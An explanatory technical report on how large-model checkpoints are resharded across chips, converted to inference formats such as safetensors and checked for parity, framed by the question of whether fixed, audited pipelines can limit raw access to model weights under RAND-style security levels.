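# Checkpoint resharding, format conversion and numerical parity testing: can fixed, audited pipelines replace raw access to model weights?

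## Why does routine engineering touch every parameter of a model?

Checkpoint resharding, format conversion and numerical parity testing are three routine jobs in the engineering of large AI models. Resharding rearranges a saved model to fit a different set of chips. Format conversion rewrites the saved model in a format another program can load. Parity testing checks that the model still computes the same thing after such a change or a move to new hardware. In each job, a program reads every one of the model's parameters, the numbers that make up the model and that a thief would want. Security planners would like to confine these parameters behind narrow interfaces, but engineers often cite these jobs as a reason to keep direct access.

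### Weights, checkpoints and optimizer state

A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. It turns the text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies these lists by large grids of numbers called matrices, or more generally tensors, and this multiplication is most of the computation. The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights, or parameters. A single matrix with 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns has about 268 million of them, and a large model has thousands of matrices.

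Training sets the weights. At each step the training program runs the model on a batch of text, measures how wrong its predictions were, and works out for every weight how fast the error would grow if that weight were raised slightly. This rate is the weight's gradient, *g*, and moving the weight the opposite way makes the error smaller. The program then applies a rule called the optimizer. The usual choice, Adam, keeps two extra numbers for each weight *w*: a running average of recent gradients, *m* (the momentum), and a running average of their squares, *v* (the variance). Leaving out a small correction for the first steps, the rule is:

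- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages, η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight moves steadily if its gradients keep the same sign but hardly moves if they keep switching sign. The averages build up over many steps, so a run restarted without them does not continue where it left off.

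Training runs on thousands of chips often lose machines and have to restart, so the training program saves a checkpoint at intervals. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the checkpointing system of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Each checkpoint includes the weights and the optimizer state from the memory of the GPUs, the chips that do the training. The optimizer state includes the momentum, the variance and a high-precision copy of the weights. The checkpoint also includes the position in the training data, the state of the random number generator, the step count and the learning-rate schedule, which come from ordinary computer memory. These take up little space compared with the GPU data, which includes several numbers for every parameter.

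### How large a checkpoint is

The size depends on how many bits each number takes. FP32, the 32-bit floating-point format, uses four bytes, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (which sets the range) and 23 for the fraction (which sets the precision). BF16 keeps the sign and the eight exponent bits but cuts the fraction to seven bits, so it covers the same range in two bytes with only two or three reliable decimal digits.

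BF16 is precise enough for most of the multiplication but poor at accumulating small updates. The next number it can represent above 1.0 is about 1.0078, so a weight of 1.0 plus an update of 0.001 rounds back to 1.0, and a thousand such updates in a row would change nothing. Training programs therefore commonly multiply in BF16 but keep a "master" copy of every weight in FP32 and apply the updates there.

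Most of a training checkpoint is not needed to run the finished model. For a model with one trillion parameters, the BF16 weights take up 2 terabytes (TB). A training checkpoint needs the FP32 master copy of the weights, the momentum and the variance, at 4 TB each, for a total of 12 TB. Saving the BF16 weights as well brings the total to 14 TB, but the program can skip them because they can be recovered by rounding the master copy. The checkpoint is smaller if developers store the momentum and variance at lower precision.

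### Why developers split a model across chips

No single chip can hold all this data. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the BF16 weights alone would fill 25 of them and the full 14 TB would fill 175, before counting gradients or the intermediate results called activations. Newer chips hold a few hundred gigabytes, so fewer are needed, but one is still not enough. A single chip would also take centuries to complete a frontier training run. Wan and colleagues report using their system on a 405-billion-parameter model spread over 8,960 GPUs.

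There are several ways to divide the work, and large runs combine them.

*Tensor parallelism* splits individual matrices across chips. For example, the matrix with 16,384 columns can be divided into eight vertical strips of 2,048. Eight chips each hold one strip, multiply the same input by it, and then exchange results to assemble the full output.

*Pipeline parallelism* divides the model by layer. In a model with 96 layers, one group of chips holds layers 1 to 12, the next group holds 13 to 24, and so on. Each group passes its activations to the one after it and immediately starts on the next batch.

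In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many sub-networks ("experts"), and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Expert parallelism* divides these experts among chips. With 256 experts and 64 chips, each chip hosts four, and each token's data goes to the chips that host its experts.

*Data parallelism* uses 32 complete copies of the model, which each process different text, average their gradients, and make the same update. Storing 32 identical sets of weights and optimizer state wastes memory. In *sharded data parallelism*, each replica stores only one thirty-second of this data, fetches the weights it lacks from the other replicas a layer at a time, and discards them after use. The version in PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, is called FSDP.

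A run might combine eight-way tensor, eight-way pipeline and 32-way data parallelism, which takes 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 chips. This combination is the run's parallelism layout. Each chip holds a shard and, in the simplest arrangement, writes it to disk. The checkpoint is then a collection of files whose boundaries follow the layout, and a single matrix may be split across many of them. Anyone loading the model onto a different number of chips has to account for those boundaries.

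### When the three jobs come up

Engineers must reshard a model whenever its layout changes. Wan and colleagues counted how often this happened on ByteDance's platform over six months. They found 1,870 cases when a pre-training run resumed, for instance after engineers removed faulty machines, gained or lost GPUs, or lengthened the stretch of text the model handles at once. Another 13,080 came from moving a model between stages, typically from pre-training on a huge body of text to post-training on smaller, specialized datasets, which uses fewer chips. The largest group, 19,844, came from evaluation, because engineers test intermediate checkpoints throughout training on separate machines with their own layout. The total is about 190 reshardings a day. It covers text, image and video models of many sizes, so it is a poor guide to how often any one frontier model is resharded. But the counts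 show that resharding is everyday work and that most of it happens outside the main training run.

Format conversion happens when a model passes from one program to another. Each training framework has its own file format and its own logic for saving and loading. The three most popular frameworks at ByteDance were Megatron-LM, FSDP and DDP, which is PyTorch's plain data parallelism. Users typically chose Megatron-LM for large language models, and its jobs averaged 301 GPUs. Wan and colleagues say this variety complicates the transfer of checkpoints between training stages and into evaluation and inference. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer users, usually happens in different software that doesn't need the optimizer state. A conversion can therefore change the names, shapes and number types of the tensors as well as the file that contains them.

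Engineers run parity tests after changing anything involved in the model's computation. They may have rewritten the model's code for another company's chip (a port), replaced a low-level routine with a faster one, or converted the weights and want to check the result. They feed the same text to the new version and to a trusted reference implementation, then compare the numerical outputs. They do this before a new version goes into service, and often many times during the weeks they spend getting a port to work. Unlike resharding and format conversion, parity testing doesn't rewrite the weights, but it still has to read them because the model multiplies by them to produce its outputs.

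### The security problem

A program that can read every parameter can also copy every parameter, unless something stops it. RAND (2024), a US research organization with long ties to national security work, explained why that matters in a study of how to protect model weights. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, data and know-how; the study cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights can skip all of this and needs only a description of the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can also remove the model's safety training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights.

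A model's size gives some protection because, as RAND noted, terabytes of data are easier to monitor than a few lines of code. But a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer 2 TB in about four and a half hours, and a thief who reached a 14 TB training checkpoint would not need to copy most of it.

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts and set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should withstand.

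| Level | Attackers the system can likely stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Plausibly, most top-priority operations by the most capable state institutions |

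Each security level adds to the measures of the one below. At SL2, RAND wanted developers to gather all copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems, which it treated as a precondition for many other controls. SL3 adds protection against insiders. Developers should authorize fewer people to access the weights and let them do so only through software interfaces hardened against copying. Code that touches the weights should offer simple forms of access and rely on as little outside code as possible. SL4 adds isolated storage and hardware limits on how fast data can leave.

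The SL3 requirements are the ones that conflict with the three jobs. Before ByteDance built its new system, its engineers commonly wrote resharding scripts and adapted them for each new case, according to Wan and colleagues. Such a script has permission to read the whole model, and its author can change what it does, so a security officer would regard the person who edits it as having the weights.

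It is hard to establish from outside how far developers have got. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and said that weights sometimes still sat on researchers' laptops. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, put the frontier companies at roughly SL3. It credited Anthropic with some controls closer to SL4, such as limits on outgoing bandwidth, though Anthropic enforced these in the network and SL4 calls for hardware enforcement. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disputed the way the report described the assessments and said RAND had made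 them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The companies' exact levels are therefore uncertain. It is much more certain that neither is secure against a determined state, since Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 placed sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers with novel chains of exploits outside what its safeguards cover, and added that no frontier developer meets that bar.

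Stricter isolation takes up engineering time, and developers have begun to measure how much. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on October 19, 2026, describes a prototype of the company's key workflows under extreme security practices, built largely to find out how much those practices would reduce productivity. In May the company had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". Engineers would still have to reshard, convert and test the models inside such an environment. Security planners call it a weight enclave when it holds only the protected weights and the systems that must read them.

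RAND was optimistic, holding that "most use cases do not require flexible read access to the full weights". Resharding, conversion and parity testing do need to read the full weights, but this access may not have to be flexible, because a program can read them the same way every time without any person seeing them. It is unclear whether the work is regular enough for that. Engineers may need raw access because each new model, chip or bug requires code that nobody could have written and approved in advance. Or the jobs may be repetitive enough for fixed pipelines, which are reviewed, signed programs that an operator can start but cannot alter or look inside.

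## How is a checkpoint moved from one parallel layout to another?

Resharding gives each chip in a new layout the part of every tensor that it needs, regardless of which chips held that part before. A resharding program has to work out which pieces of which files to read and where to put them. It doesn't have to change any of the numbers, so resharding should be the easiest of the three jobs to automate and check.

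### A worked example

Suppose that four chips trained a model containing a matrix with 12 rows and 8 columns, and that each chip saved three of the rows to its own file. In FP32 a row takes up 32 bytes. Engineers now want to load the matrix onto three chips, with four rows on each. Besides the data, the checkpoint includes metadata describing every shard. Rows, columns and bytes count from zero:

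| Tensor | Global shape | Offset | Length | File | First byte | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer0.weight | 12 × 8 | (0, 0) | 3 × 8 | chip0 | 0 | 96 |
| layer0.weight | 12 × 8 | (3, 0) | 3 × 8 | chip1 | 0 | 96 |
| layer0.weight | 12 × 8 | (6, 0) | 3 × 8 | chip2 | 0 | 96 |
| layer0.weight | 12 × 8 | (9, 0) | 3 × 8 | chip3 | 0 | 96 |

The global shape is the size of the whole matrix. The offset is the row and column where the shard starts, and the length is the shard's size. The last three columns give the shard's location on disk.

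New chip 0 needs rows 0 to 3, so it takes everything old chip 0 saved and the first row from old chip 1. A program finds this by comparing ranges. If an old shard starts at row *a* and has *m* rows, and a new shard starts at row *b* and has *n* rows, then:

- the rows they share start at max(a, b)
- they stop just before min(a + m, b + n)

If the second number is no larger than the first, the two shards share nothing. For old chip 1 (a = 3, m = 3) and new chip 1 (b = 4, n = 4), the shared rows start at 4 and stop before 6. Row 4 is one row into the old file, so the program reads 64 bytes starting at byte 32. Repeating this for every pair of shards gives the full plan:

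| New chip | First read | Second read |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (rows 0–3) | rows 0–2: all of file chip0 | row 3: bytes 0–31 of chip1 |
| 1 (rows 4–7) | rows 4–5: bytes 32–95 of chip1 | rows 6–7: bytes 0–63 of chip2 |
| 2 (rows 8–11) | row 8: bytes 64–95 of chip2 | rows 9–11: all of chip3 |

Each new chip reads 128 bytes. The total is 384 bytes, the size of the matrix, so the program reads every number exactly once.

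If the layout also splits the matrix by column, the program compares both row and column ranges, and the overlap is a rectangle. Files usually store a matrix row by row, so a narrow rectangle is stored in many short, separate runs and takes many small reads. Changing the pipeline layout is simpler because whole layers move from one chip to another.

The plan depends only on the metadata and the new layout. NVIDIA's *NeMo Distributed Checkpoint User Guide* describes a function that returns the metadata of every tensor in a checkpoint without loading the data. A planning program could therefore run without access to the weights, and only the program that reads the data would need that access.

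### Offline scripts and load-time resharding

An offline script reads the old checkpoint, cuts the tensors to fit the new layout and writes the result as a second checkpoint. ByteDance's engineers used to run their scripts as separate jobs, which downloaded a checkpoint, resharded it and uploaded the new version while the training or evaluation run waited. Wan and colleagues report that a job took 31 minutes on average when a training run resumed, and 10 or 11 minutes for a move between training stages or an evaluation. They counted 34,794 reshardings in six months. At those speeds, doing them all offline would take about 6,600 hours of job time and write an extra checkpoint each time.

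The scripts were also hard to maintain. Each one needed rules for how every model component behaves under every kind of parallelism, and the longest ran to 3,193 lines of Python. The output fits only one layout, so a team that wants a 14 TB training checkpoint in three other layouts ends up with four copies.

Load-time resharding avoids writing a second checkpoint. When a run starts, each chip computes which slices it needs and reads them from the unchanged files on disk straight into memory, as in the example, so the same files work for every layout.

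Several copies of a checkpoint may still exist. ByteDance keeps all its checkpoints so that it can trace problems later, and moves the older ones to cheaper disks. NeMo, NVIDIA's training framework, writes two identical folders for each checkpoint, one as the latest and one for its list of best checkpoints. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each folder is about 1.4 TB. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning for one of the Qwen models, describes saving a 923 GB checkpoint for resuming training and a separate 225 GB set of BF16 weights for serving and evaluation. With load-time resharding, the number of copies depends on retention and export rules like these, so a security team can limit it without preventing layout changes.

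### ByteCheckpoint

In ByteCheckpoint, each training process writes one file of weights, one of optimizer state and one of small items such as the state of the random number generator. Some processes also save their position in the training data, along with any text they have read but not yet used. A single global metadata file, much like the table above, lists the name, offsets, lengths, file and byte range of every shard, plus details such as the device that held it.

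Under data parallelism, many processes hold the same weights, so only one copy has to go to disk. In earlier systems the first replica wrote that copy, which delayed the whole run. ByteCheckpoint assigns each shard to the process with the least to write so far. The GPUs copy their data to main memory, which pauses training for less than a second, and background processes write it to storage. Planning a save for the 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs took 62 seconds, so the program makes the plan once and reuses it until the run restarts.

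Loading takes six steps:

1. Every process reads the global metadata file.
2. Each process compares the shards it needs with the shards on disk and lists the pieces to read.
3. A coordinator collects the lists. Where several replicas need the same data, it divides the reading among them.
4. The coordinator sends each process its final list.
5. The processes read their pieces into ordinary memory, copy them to the GPUs and pass them to the other replicas over the fast network between GPUs. These stages overlap in time.
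6. All processes wait until the last one has finished, so that training never starts on a half-loaded model.

Wan and colleagues compared the resharding times with those of two open-source systems, PyTorch's Distributed Checkpoint (DCP) and the checkpointing library in Megatron-LM. They used a video model with 4 billion parameters and a language model with 70 billion. These are the times to load weights and optimizer state into the new layout:

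| Model | GPUs before → after | ByteCheckpoint | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B video | 32 → 64 | 16 s | 75 s (DCP) |
| 4B video | 128 → 64 | 14 s | 91 s (DCP) |
| 70B language | 2,400 → 4,800 | 62 s | 126 s (Megatron) |
| 70B language | 4,800 → 2,400 | 54 s | 65 s (Megatron) |

Neither comparison system could use ByteDance's file system, so Wan and colleagues wrote the code to connect them, and the exact ratios may partly reflect the quality of that code. But even the slowest time in the table is far below the half hour an offline script needed to resume a run. Including the state of the training data raised ByteCheckpoint's times for the language model to 401 and 116 seconds, because a few processes hold all the unused text and the others must wait for them.

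ByteCheckpoint uses a separate planner for each training framework to translate that framework's description of its shards into the common form. The rest of the code is shared by all frameworks. The system is about 20,000 lines of Python, which is a lot to audit, but engineers don't have to edit it every time the number of GPUs changes.

### Optimizer state that cuts across tensors

Unlike the shards in the example, shards of optimizer state often aren't rectangular. To divide the state evenly among data-parallel replicas, many programs put all the numbers in one long list and cut it into equal parts, even if a cut falls in the middle of a row.

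NVIDIA's guide illustrates this with a matrix of two rows, 0 to 5 and 6 to 11. Two-way tensor parallelism gives the first group of chips the left half, with 0, 1, 2 in the top row and 6, 7, 8 in the bottom row. Laid out in a line, these are 0, 1, 2, 6, 7, 8, and three replicas get two numbers each. The middle replica holds 2 and 6, which no single offset and length can describe because 2 ends the half's top row and 6 starts its bottom row.

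PyTorch's FSDP solved the problem by having the chips exchange data until they had complete tensors to save. Wan and colleagues instead cut each irregular shard into rectangles and list them separately, so the pair above becomes two rectangles of one number each. The metadata grows slightly, but the chips don't have to exchange data before saving. This reduced the processing time from 4.12 seconds to 0.21 for a 13-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, and from 5.84 seconds to 0.19 for a 30-billion-parameter model on 64 GPUs.

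In Megatron Core, the library underneath Megatron-LM, the weights can always move to any layout, but whether the optimizer state can depends on its checkpoint format. According to NVIDIA's *dist_checkpointing package*, the documentation for its checkpoint code, the default format is fast but doesn't allow a change in model parallelism. The user guide adds that the number of data replicas can still change. A second format allows any change of layout but is about ten times slower. NVIDIA recommends training with the fast format, switching to the flexible one when the layout has to change, and switching back after saving at least one checkpoint in the new layout.

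Other developers avoid the awkward cuts. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on the training software for the Olmo models, describes flattening each tensor separately and dividing it into equal parts, so that no shard contains pieces of two tensors. Tensors that are small or don't divide evenly stay whole on every replica, which wastes some memory. *MatrixFSDP* (2026) keeps each matrix whole on a single chip because Muon, a newer optimizer, works on a complete matrix at a time. A separate file records what each chip holds. To change the layout, the program numbers the values in each parameter in order, starting from 0, and regroups them for the chips in the new layout. The same code handles the state of both optimizers, Muon and a version of Adam.

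### Universal Checkpointing

*Universal Checkpointing* (Lian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library, that writes a second checkpoint usable with any layout. Training saves its usual layout-specific files. When engineers change the layout, a converter rebuilds each parameter in full and writes three FP32 files for it, one with the weights and one for each of Adam's two running averages. These "atomic" files contain no chip numbers, shard boundaries or padding. The new run loads them one layer at a time, and each chip keeps its own part.

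To rebuild a parameter, the converter has to know how its pieces relate to each other. Lian and colleagues define a set of patterns, each with its own rule:

| Pattern | What the chips hold | How the converter rebuilds the tensor |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | One chip has the whole tensor | Copies it |
| Replicate | Several chips have the same tensor | Keeps the first copy |
| Shard (four variants) | Each chip has a different piece | Joins the pieces in order |
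| Partial | Chips have versions that they updated separately | Averages them |

The last rule is an exception to the claim that resharding only moves data, because averaging is arithmetic. The result is rounded, and there is no single original to compare it with. Lian and colleagues include the rule for what they call asynchronous training, in which chips update some parameters independently. A pipeline that promises exact copies would have to exclude such parameters or treat the averaging as a separate step.

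The converter spreads the work over many machines and the processor cores in each, which made it 14 to 257 times faster than converting one parameter at a time. For a 7-billion-parameter model on four machines, saving, converting and loading took 1.4 minutes in total. For a one-trillion-parameter model on 1,024 AMD GPUs, they took 4.1 minutes, including 2.9 minutes for conversion. Loading the atomic files took about 10 seconds longer than loading an ordinary checkpoint.

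Lian and colleagues also describe using the system in an emergency during the training of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. On July 4, 2022, after almost three months of training, the team's allocation of 48 machines ended, and the replacement cluster had only 24. The team resharded the checkpoint and continued training on the smaller cluster.

In their tests, Universal Checkpointing handled some layout changes that made DCP and Megatron's library stop with errors. DCP failed when the tensor and pipeline split changed, and Megatron's library failed on a mixture-of-experts model. The Megatron result is now out of date. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives the example of a checkpoint saved with two-way tensor and four-way expert parallelism that loads with four-way tensor and eight-way expert parallelism, without conversion.

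### PyTorch, Google's Orbax and transfers without a disk

Most of these systems now work in much the same way. *Distributed Checkpoint*, PyTorch's documentation for DCP, describes at least one file per process, a shared metadata object, a plan made by each process, and a coordinator that can adjust the plans. Each read instruction gives a length and the positions in the stored shard and the destination. PyTorch doesn't guarantee that one version can read checkpoints saved by another. Megatron Core's current version already can't directly load optimizer state from version 0.14 or earlier, and NVIDIA's workaround is to run a dummy training job in version 0.15 that loads the old checkpoint and saves it again. A fixed pipeline would have to keep old versions of its code for as long as anyone might need the old files.

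To load a checkpoint with Google's library for JAX, its framework for numerical computing, the user supplies an "abstract" version of the model that gives the desired shape, number type and layout of every tensor but no values. The library uses this and the checkpoint's index to plan its reads. Gaffney, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Orbax* that if the set of chips has changed and the user gives no new layout, the library does not infer one.

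Chips often read more data than they need, because storage systems keep data in chunks and have to read a whole chunk to get any of it. Suppose that 64 chips saved a matrix as a grid of 16 by 4 blocks, with each block stored as one chunk, and 64 chips now have to load it as 64 horizontal strips. Each strip crosses four blocks but uses only a quarter of the rows in each, so every chip reads four times what it keeps. Smaller chunks fix this, but engineers have to choose the chunk size when saving the checkpoint. In one test with a 70-billion-parameter model on 128 chips, smaller chunks cut the loading time from 45 seconds to 13.

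Some newer systems change layouts without going through the disk. *DynaTrain* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the old and new layouts as two maps of the same model. It uses the overlap between them to work out what each GPU should keep, send and receive, then moves the data directly between GPUs. It changed the layout of a 70-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs in under 2 seconds, and of a 235-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model in 4.36 seconds. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiveR*, found that loading the checkpoint took only 55 of the 127 seconds needed to restart a run on 32 GPUs. Most of the rest went on reconnecting the GPUs and warming them up, so their system prepares the new layout while training continues on the old one.

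Live transfer suits planned changes because it needs advance warning. A machine that has lost power can't send anything, so LiveR falls back on ordinary checkpoints in that case. Live transfer is also becoming a standard library operation. *NCCL M2N* (2026) describes resharding as an operation in NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. The caller describes each layout by the tensor's global shape, the grid of chips and the way the tensor maps onto that grid. The operation can be used during reinforcement learning to send new weights from the chips that train a model to the chips that generate text with it. If both groups of chips are inside the weight enclave, nobody has to write a file or run a script for this transfer.

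### Padding, fused matrices, copies and experts

The range comparison is simple enough to specify completely. Most of the difficulty is in describing correctly what each shard contains.

*Padding* extends a tensor so that it divides evenly among chips. A parameter with 1,024 numbers doesn't divide by three, so a training program may add two zeros and give each of three chips 342 numbers. If the next run uses two chips and the converter doesn't remove the zeros, each chip gets 513 numbers instead of 512. Universal Checkpointing strips the padding when it rebuilds a parameter and adds new padding if the target layout needs it. Megatron Core has a setting that strips or adds zeros when the stored and expected shapes differ. Engineers commonly need it for the embedding table, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The setting also relaxes a check that would otherwise stop the load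 when a shape is wrong, so a careful pipeline would allow it only for tensors listed by name.

*Fused matrices* are harder to reshard. In the attention part of a layer, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. Programs often stack the three matrices that produce them into one for speed. In many recent models the query part is larger, because several query "heads" (parallel units of attention) share one key head and one value head. For example, if a model has 32 query heads, 8 key heads and 8 value heads, each with 128 rows, its fused matrix has 4,096 query rows, then 1,024 key rows, then 1,024 value rows, or 6,144 in total.

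Splitting this matrix in half would give the first of two chips only queries. Each chip needs half of each part, so the first one holds rows 0–2,047, 4,096–4,607 and 5,120–5,631. If a converter joins the two shards end to end, the resulting matrix has the right shape and values, but its rows are in the wrong order. It would load without an error, but the model would compute nonsense. Lian and colleagues describe a pattern for shards made of separated pieces that uses the sizes of the three parts to put the rows back in place.

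Copies appear when a layout has more chips than pieces of a tensor. If 16 chips share a layer with 8 key heads, each head has to be on two chips. Small tensors, such as those that normalize activations, are usually on every chip. The saving program should write each copied piece or tensor only once. To do this, Megatron Core numbers every copy. It also counts how many main copies cover each cell of a tensor's grid, and reports an error if the count isn't one, because the layout description then has a gap or an overlap. This check doesn't test whether the copies agree. Universal Checkpointing keeps the first copy and ignores the others, so if a bug had made them differ during training, resharding would hide the difference. Comparing the copies first would take little extra work.

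*Experts* need numbers that identify them across the whole model. With 256 experts on 64 chips, expert 5 is the second of four on chip 1. On 32 chips it is the sixth of eight on chip 0. A checkpoint that recorded only the position on the chip would mix the experts up, and the router would send tokens to the wrong ones. Some programs also stack the experts of a layer into one large matrix and split every expert across chips, which again produces separated pieces.

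Nobody has to look at the weights in any of these cases, because the rules depend on names, shapes and positions, but someone does have to write the rules. Wan and colleagues note that new forms of attention changed how some tensors were arranged, so their scripts needed new code. Lian and colleagues expect that supporting a new kind of parallelism outside their patterns would take real implementation work. A fixed program can take a new number of chips as an input, but a new model architecture may need a new version of the program and another review.

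### Checking the result bit for bit

Pure resharding moves numbers without changing them, so a program can check it exactly. For each tensor in the old and new layouts, the program puts the pieces in their original order, leaves out the padding, and computes a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which reduces any amount of data to 32 bytes. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different hash. If the hashes match for every tensor, the two versions are identical for all practical purposes.

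Hashing the files themselves wouldn't work because the new layout divides the same numbers among different files. The number type also has to stay the same, since rounding FP32 weights to BF16 changes the bits. Such rounding is part of format conversion and needs a different test.

The comparison can miss errors in the code that reassembles the tensors. If the same faulty routine reads both layouts, it may make the same mistake twice and produce matching hashes. Resharding from layout A to layout B and back to A can also hide errors, because an error in one direction can cancel an error in the other. It is safer to compute the reference hashes with separate code, or from the original, unsplit tensors of a small model.

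Published tests are often less strict than this. Lian and colleagues trained a 350-million-parameter model for 100 steps, resharded it into several layouts, trained for another 100 steps and found that the model's error curves matched. Wan and colleagues relied on similar curves and on unit tests, which they don't describe in detail. Matching curves show that nothing went badly wrong, but a few misplaced rows of optimizer state might not change them visibly.

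An exact comparison is practical, at least on a small scale. *MoE Pretraining* (2026), a study of how the layout affects mixture-of-experts models, included a self-test before every training job, using a tiny model and four processes. In that test, a checkpoint saved in one layout and loaded in another reproduced all weights and optimizer state exactly.

The same self-test also compared the model's error and gradients on several processes with those on a single process, and allowed a relative difference of up to one part in 10,000. Chips in a different layout add up their results in a different order, which changes the rounding. Wan and colleagues likewise report an exact match in the error after a restart only for runs that kept their layout, including a 175-billion-parameter model in production. A pipeline should therefore check that the stored numbers match exactly before the new run takes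 its first step.

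## What changes when a training checkpoint becomes an inference file?

An inference file holds a model's weights in a form that serving software can load. To make one, a converter drops the optimizer state, joins the shards, renames the tensors, rearranges some of them and usually rounds the numbers to a smaller type. Most of these steps only move numbers, as resharding does, so a program can reverse them and check that every bit comes back. Rounding is irreversible, but a program can still predict its result exactly.

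### One layer, step by step

Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, has 16 layers and 1,235,814,400 parameters. Suppose that engineers have trained it further in Megatron Core and now want it in the format of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models. Many inference programs read that format. NVIDIA's *Megatron Bridge Conversion Technical Details* gives the full list of matching names for Qwen3, a similar model, and Llama's layers use the same names apart from two small tensors that they lack. This is the first layer, without the prefixes "decoder.layers.0" and "model.layers.0":

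| Training checkpoint | Shape | Inference file | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| self_attention.linear_qkv.layer_norm_weight | 2,048 | input_layernorm.weight | 2,048 |
| self_attention.linear_qkv.weight | 3,072 × 2,048 | self_attn.q_proj.weight | 2,048 × 2,048 |
| | | self_attn.k_proj.weight | 512 × 2,048 |
| | | self_attn.v_proj.weight | 512 × 2,048 |
| self_attention.linear_proj.weight | 2,048 × 2,048 | self_attn.o_proj.weight | 2,048 × 2,048 |
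| mlp.linear_fc1.layer_norm_weight | 2,048 | post_attention_layernorm.weight | 2,048 |
| mlp.linear_fc1.weight | 16,384 × 2,048 | mlp.gate_proj.weight | 8,192 × 2,048 |
| | | mlp.up_proj.weight | 8,192 × 2,048 |
| mlp.linear_fc2.weight | 2,048 × 8,192 | mlp.down_proj.weight | 2,048 × 8,192 |

Six tensors become nine. Over the whole model, 98 become 146.

The converter doesn't need to read the optimizer state, so it leaves it out. If tensor parallelism split the model across two chips, each chip has half of every matrix and a full copy of the small normalization tensors. The converter joins the halves and keeps one copy of the normalization tensors.

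The converter then splits the fused matrices. The model has 32 query heads, 8 key heads and 8 value heads, with 64 rows each. Megatron stores four query heads, then the key head and the value head that they share, and repeats this pattern eight times. Each group has 384 rows, with the queries in rows 0–255, the key in rows 256–319 and the value in rows 320–383. A cut between two groups therefore gives each chip complete groups. To build the separate key matrix, the converter joins rows 256–319 of each group, in order.

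The matrix "linear_fc1" combines two parts of the layer's feed-forward block, called gate and up. On a single chip, all the gate rows come before the up rows. With two chips, each holds half of the gate rows followed by half of the up rows, so the converter has to separate the gate rows from the up rows on each chip before joining the two halves of each part.

Some conversions also transpose matrices. PyTorch stores a matrix with one row per output, while JAX programs usually store one row per input. Megatron and Hugging Face both follow PyTorch, so the matrices in this example keep their orientation.

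A less obvious difference is in rotary position encoding, which most current models use to track word order. It groups the 64 numbers of each query and key head into 32 pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. Meta's original Llama code pairs neighbours (0 with 1, 2 with 3, and so on), while Hugging Face's code pairs 0 with 32, 1 with 33, and so on. A converter from Meta's format to Hugging Face's therefore has to put the rows of every query and key head in the order 0, 2, 4, …, 62, 1, 3, 5, …, 63. The model compares a query with a key by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products, so reordering both in the same way doesn't change the result. Megatron's default pairing matches Hugging Face's, so the example needs no reordering.

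The last special case is outside the layers. A language model has an embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, and an output matrix, which turns the final list into logits. Llama 3.2 1B uses one matrix for both jobs, an arrangement called tied embeddings that saves 263 million parameters, about a fifth of the model's size. During training, the first and last groups of chips may each hold a copy of this matrix. The converter writes one copy, and a setting in the model's configuration file makes the inference program use it for both jobs.

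Finally, the converter casts the FP32 weights to BF16 and writes the file.

### The safetensors format

Hugging Face's standard file format is safetensors. Its specification, in Hugging Face's *safetensors*, divides the file into three parts:

| Part | Length | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Header length | 8 bytes | The number N, an unsigned 64-bit integer with its least significant byte first |
| Header | N bytes | A description of every tensor, in JSON (a plain-text format), starting with "{" |
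| Data | The rest of the file | The raw bytes of the tensors, row by row |

A file with only two tensors from the example could have this header:

```
{"model.layers.0.input_layernorm.weight":
   {"dtype": "BF16", "shape": [2048], "data_offsets": [0, 4096]},
 "model.layers.0.self_attn.k_proj.weight":
   {"dtype": "BF16", "shape": [512, 2048], "data_offsets": [4096, 2101248]}}
```

The offsets are measured from the start of the data, and the second offset is one past the tensor's last byte. The key matrix has 512 × 2,048 numbers of two bytes each, or 2,097,152 bytes, which is the difference between its offsets. It starts at byte 8 + N + 4,096 of the file. The header may also contain an entry called "__metadata__", which can hold any text labels.

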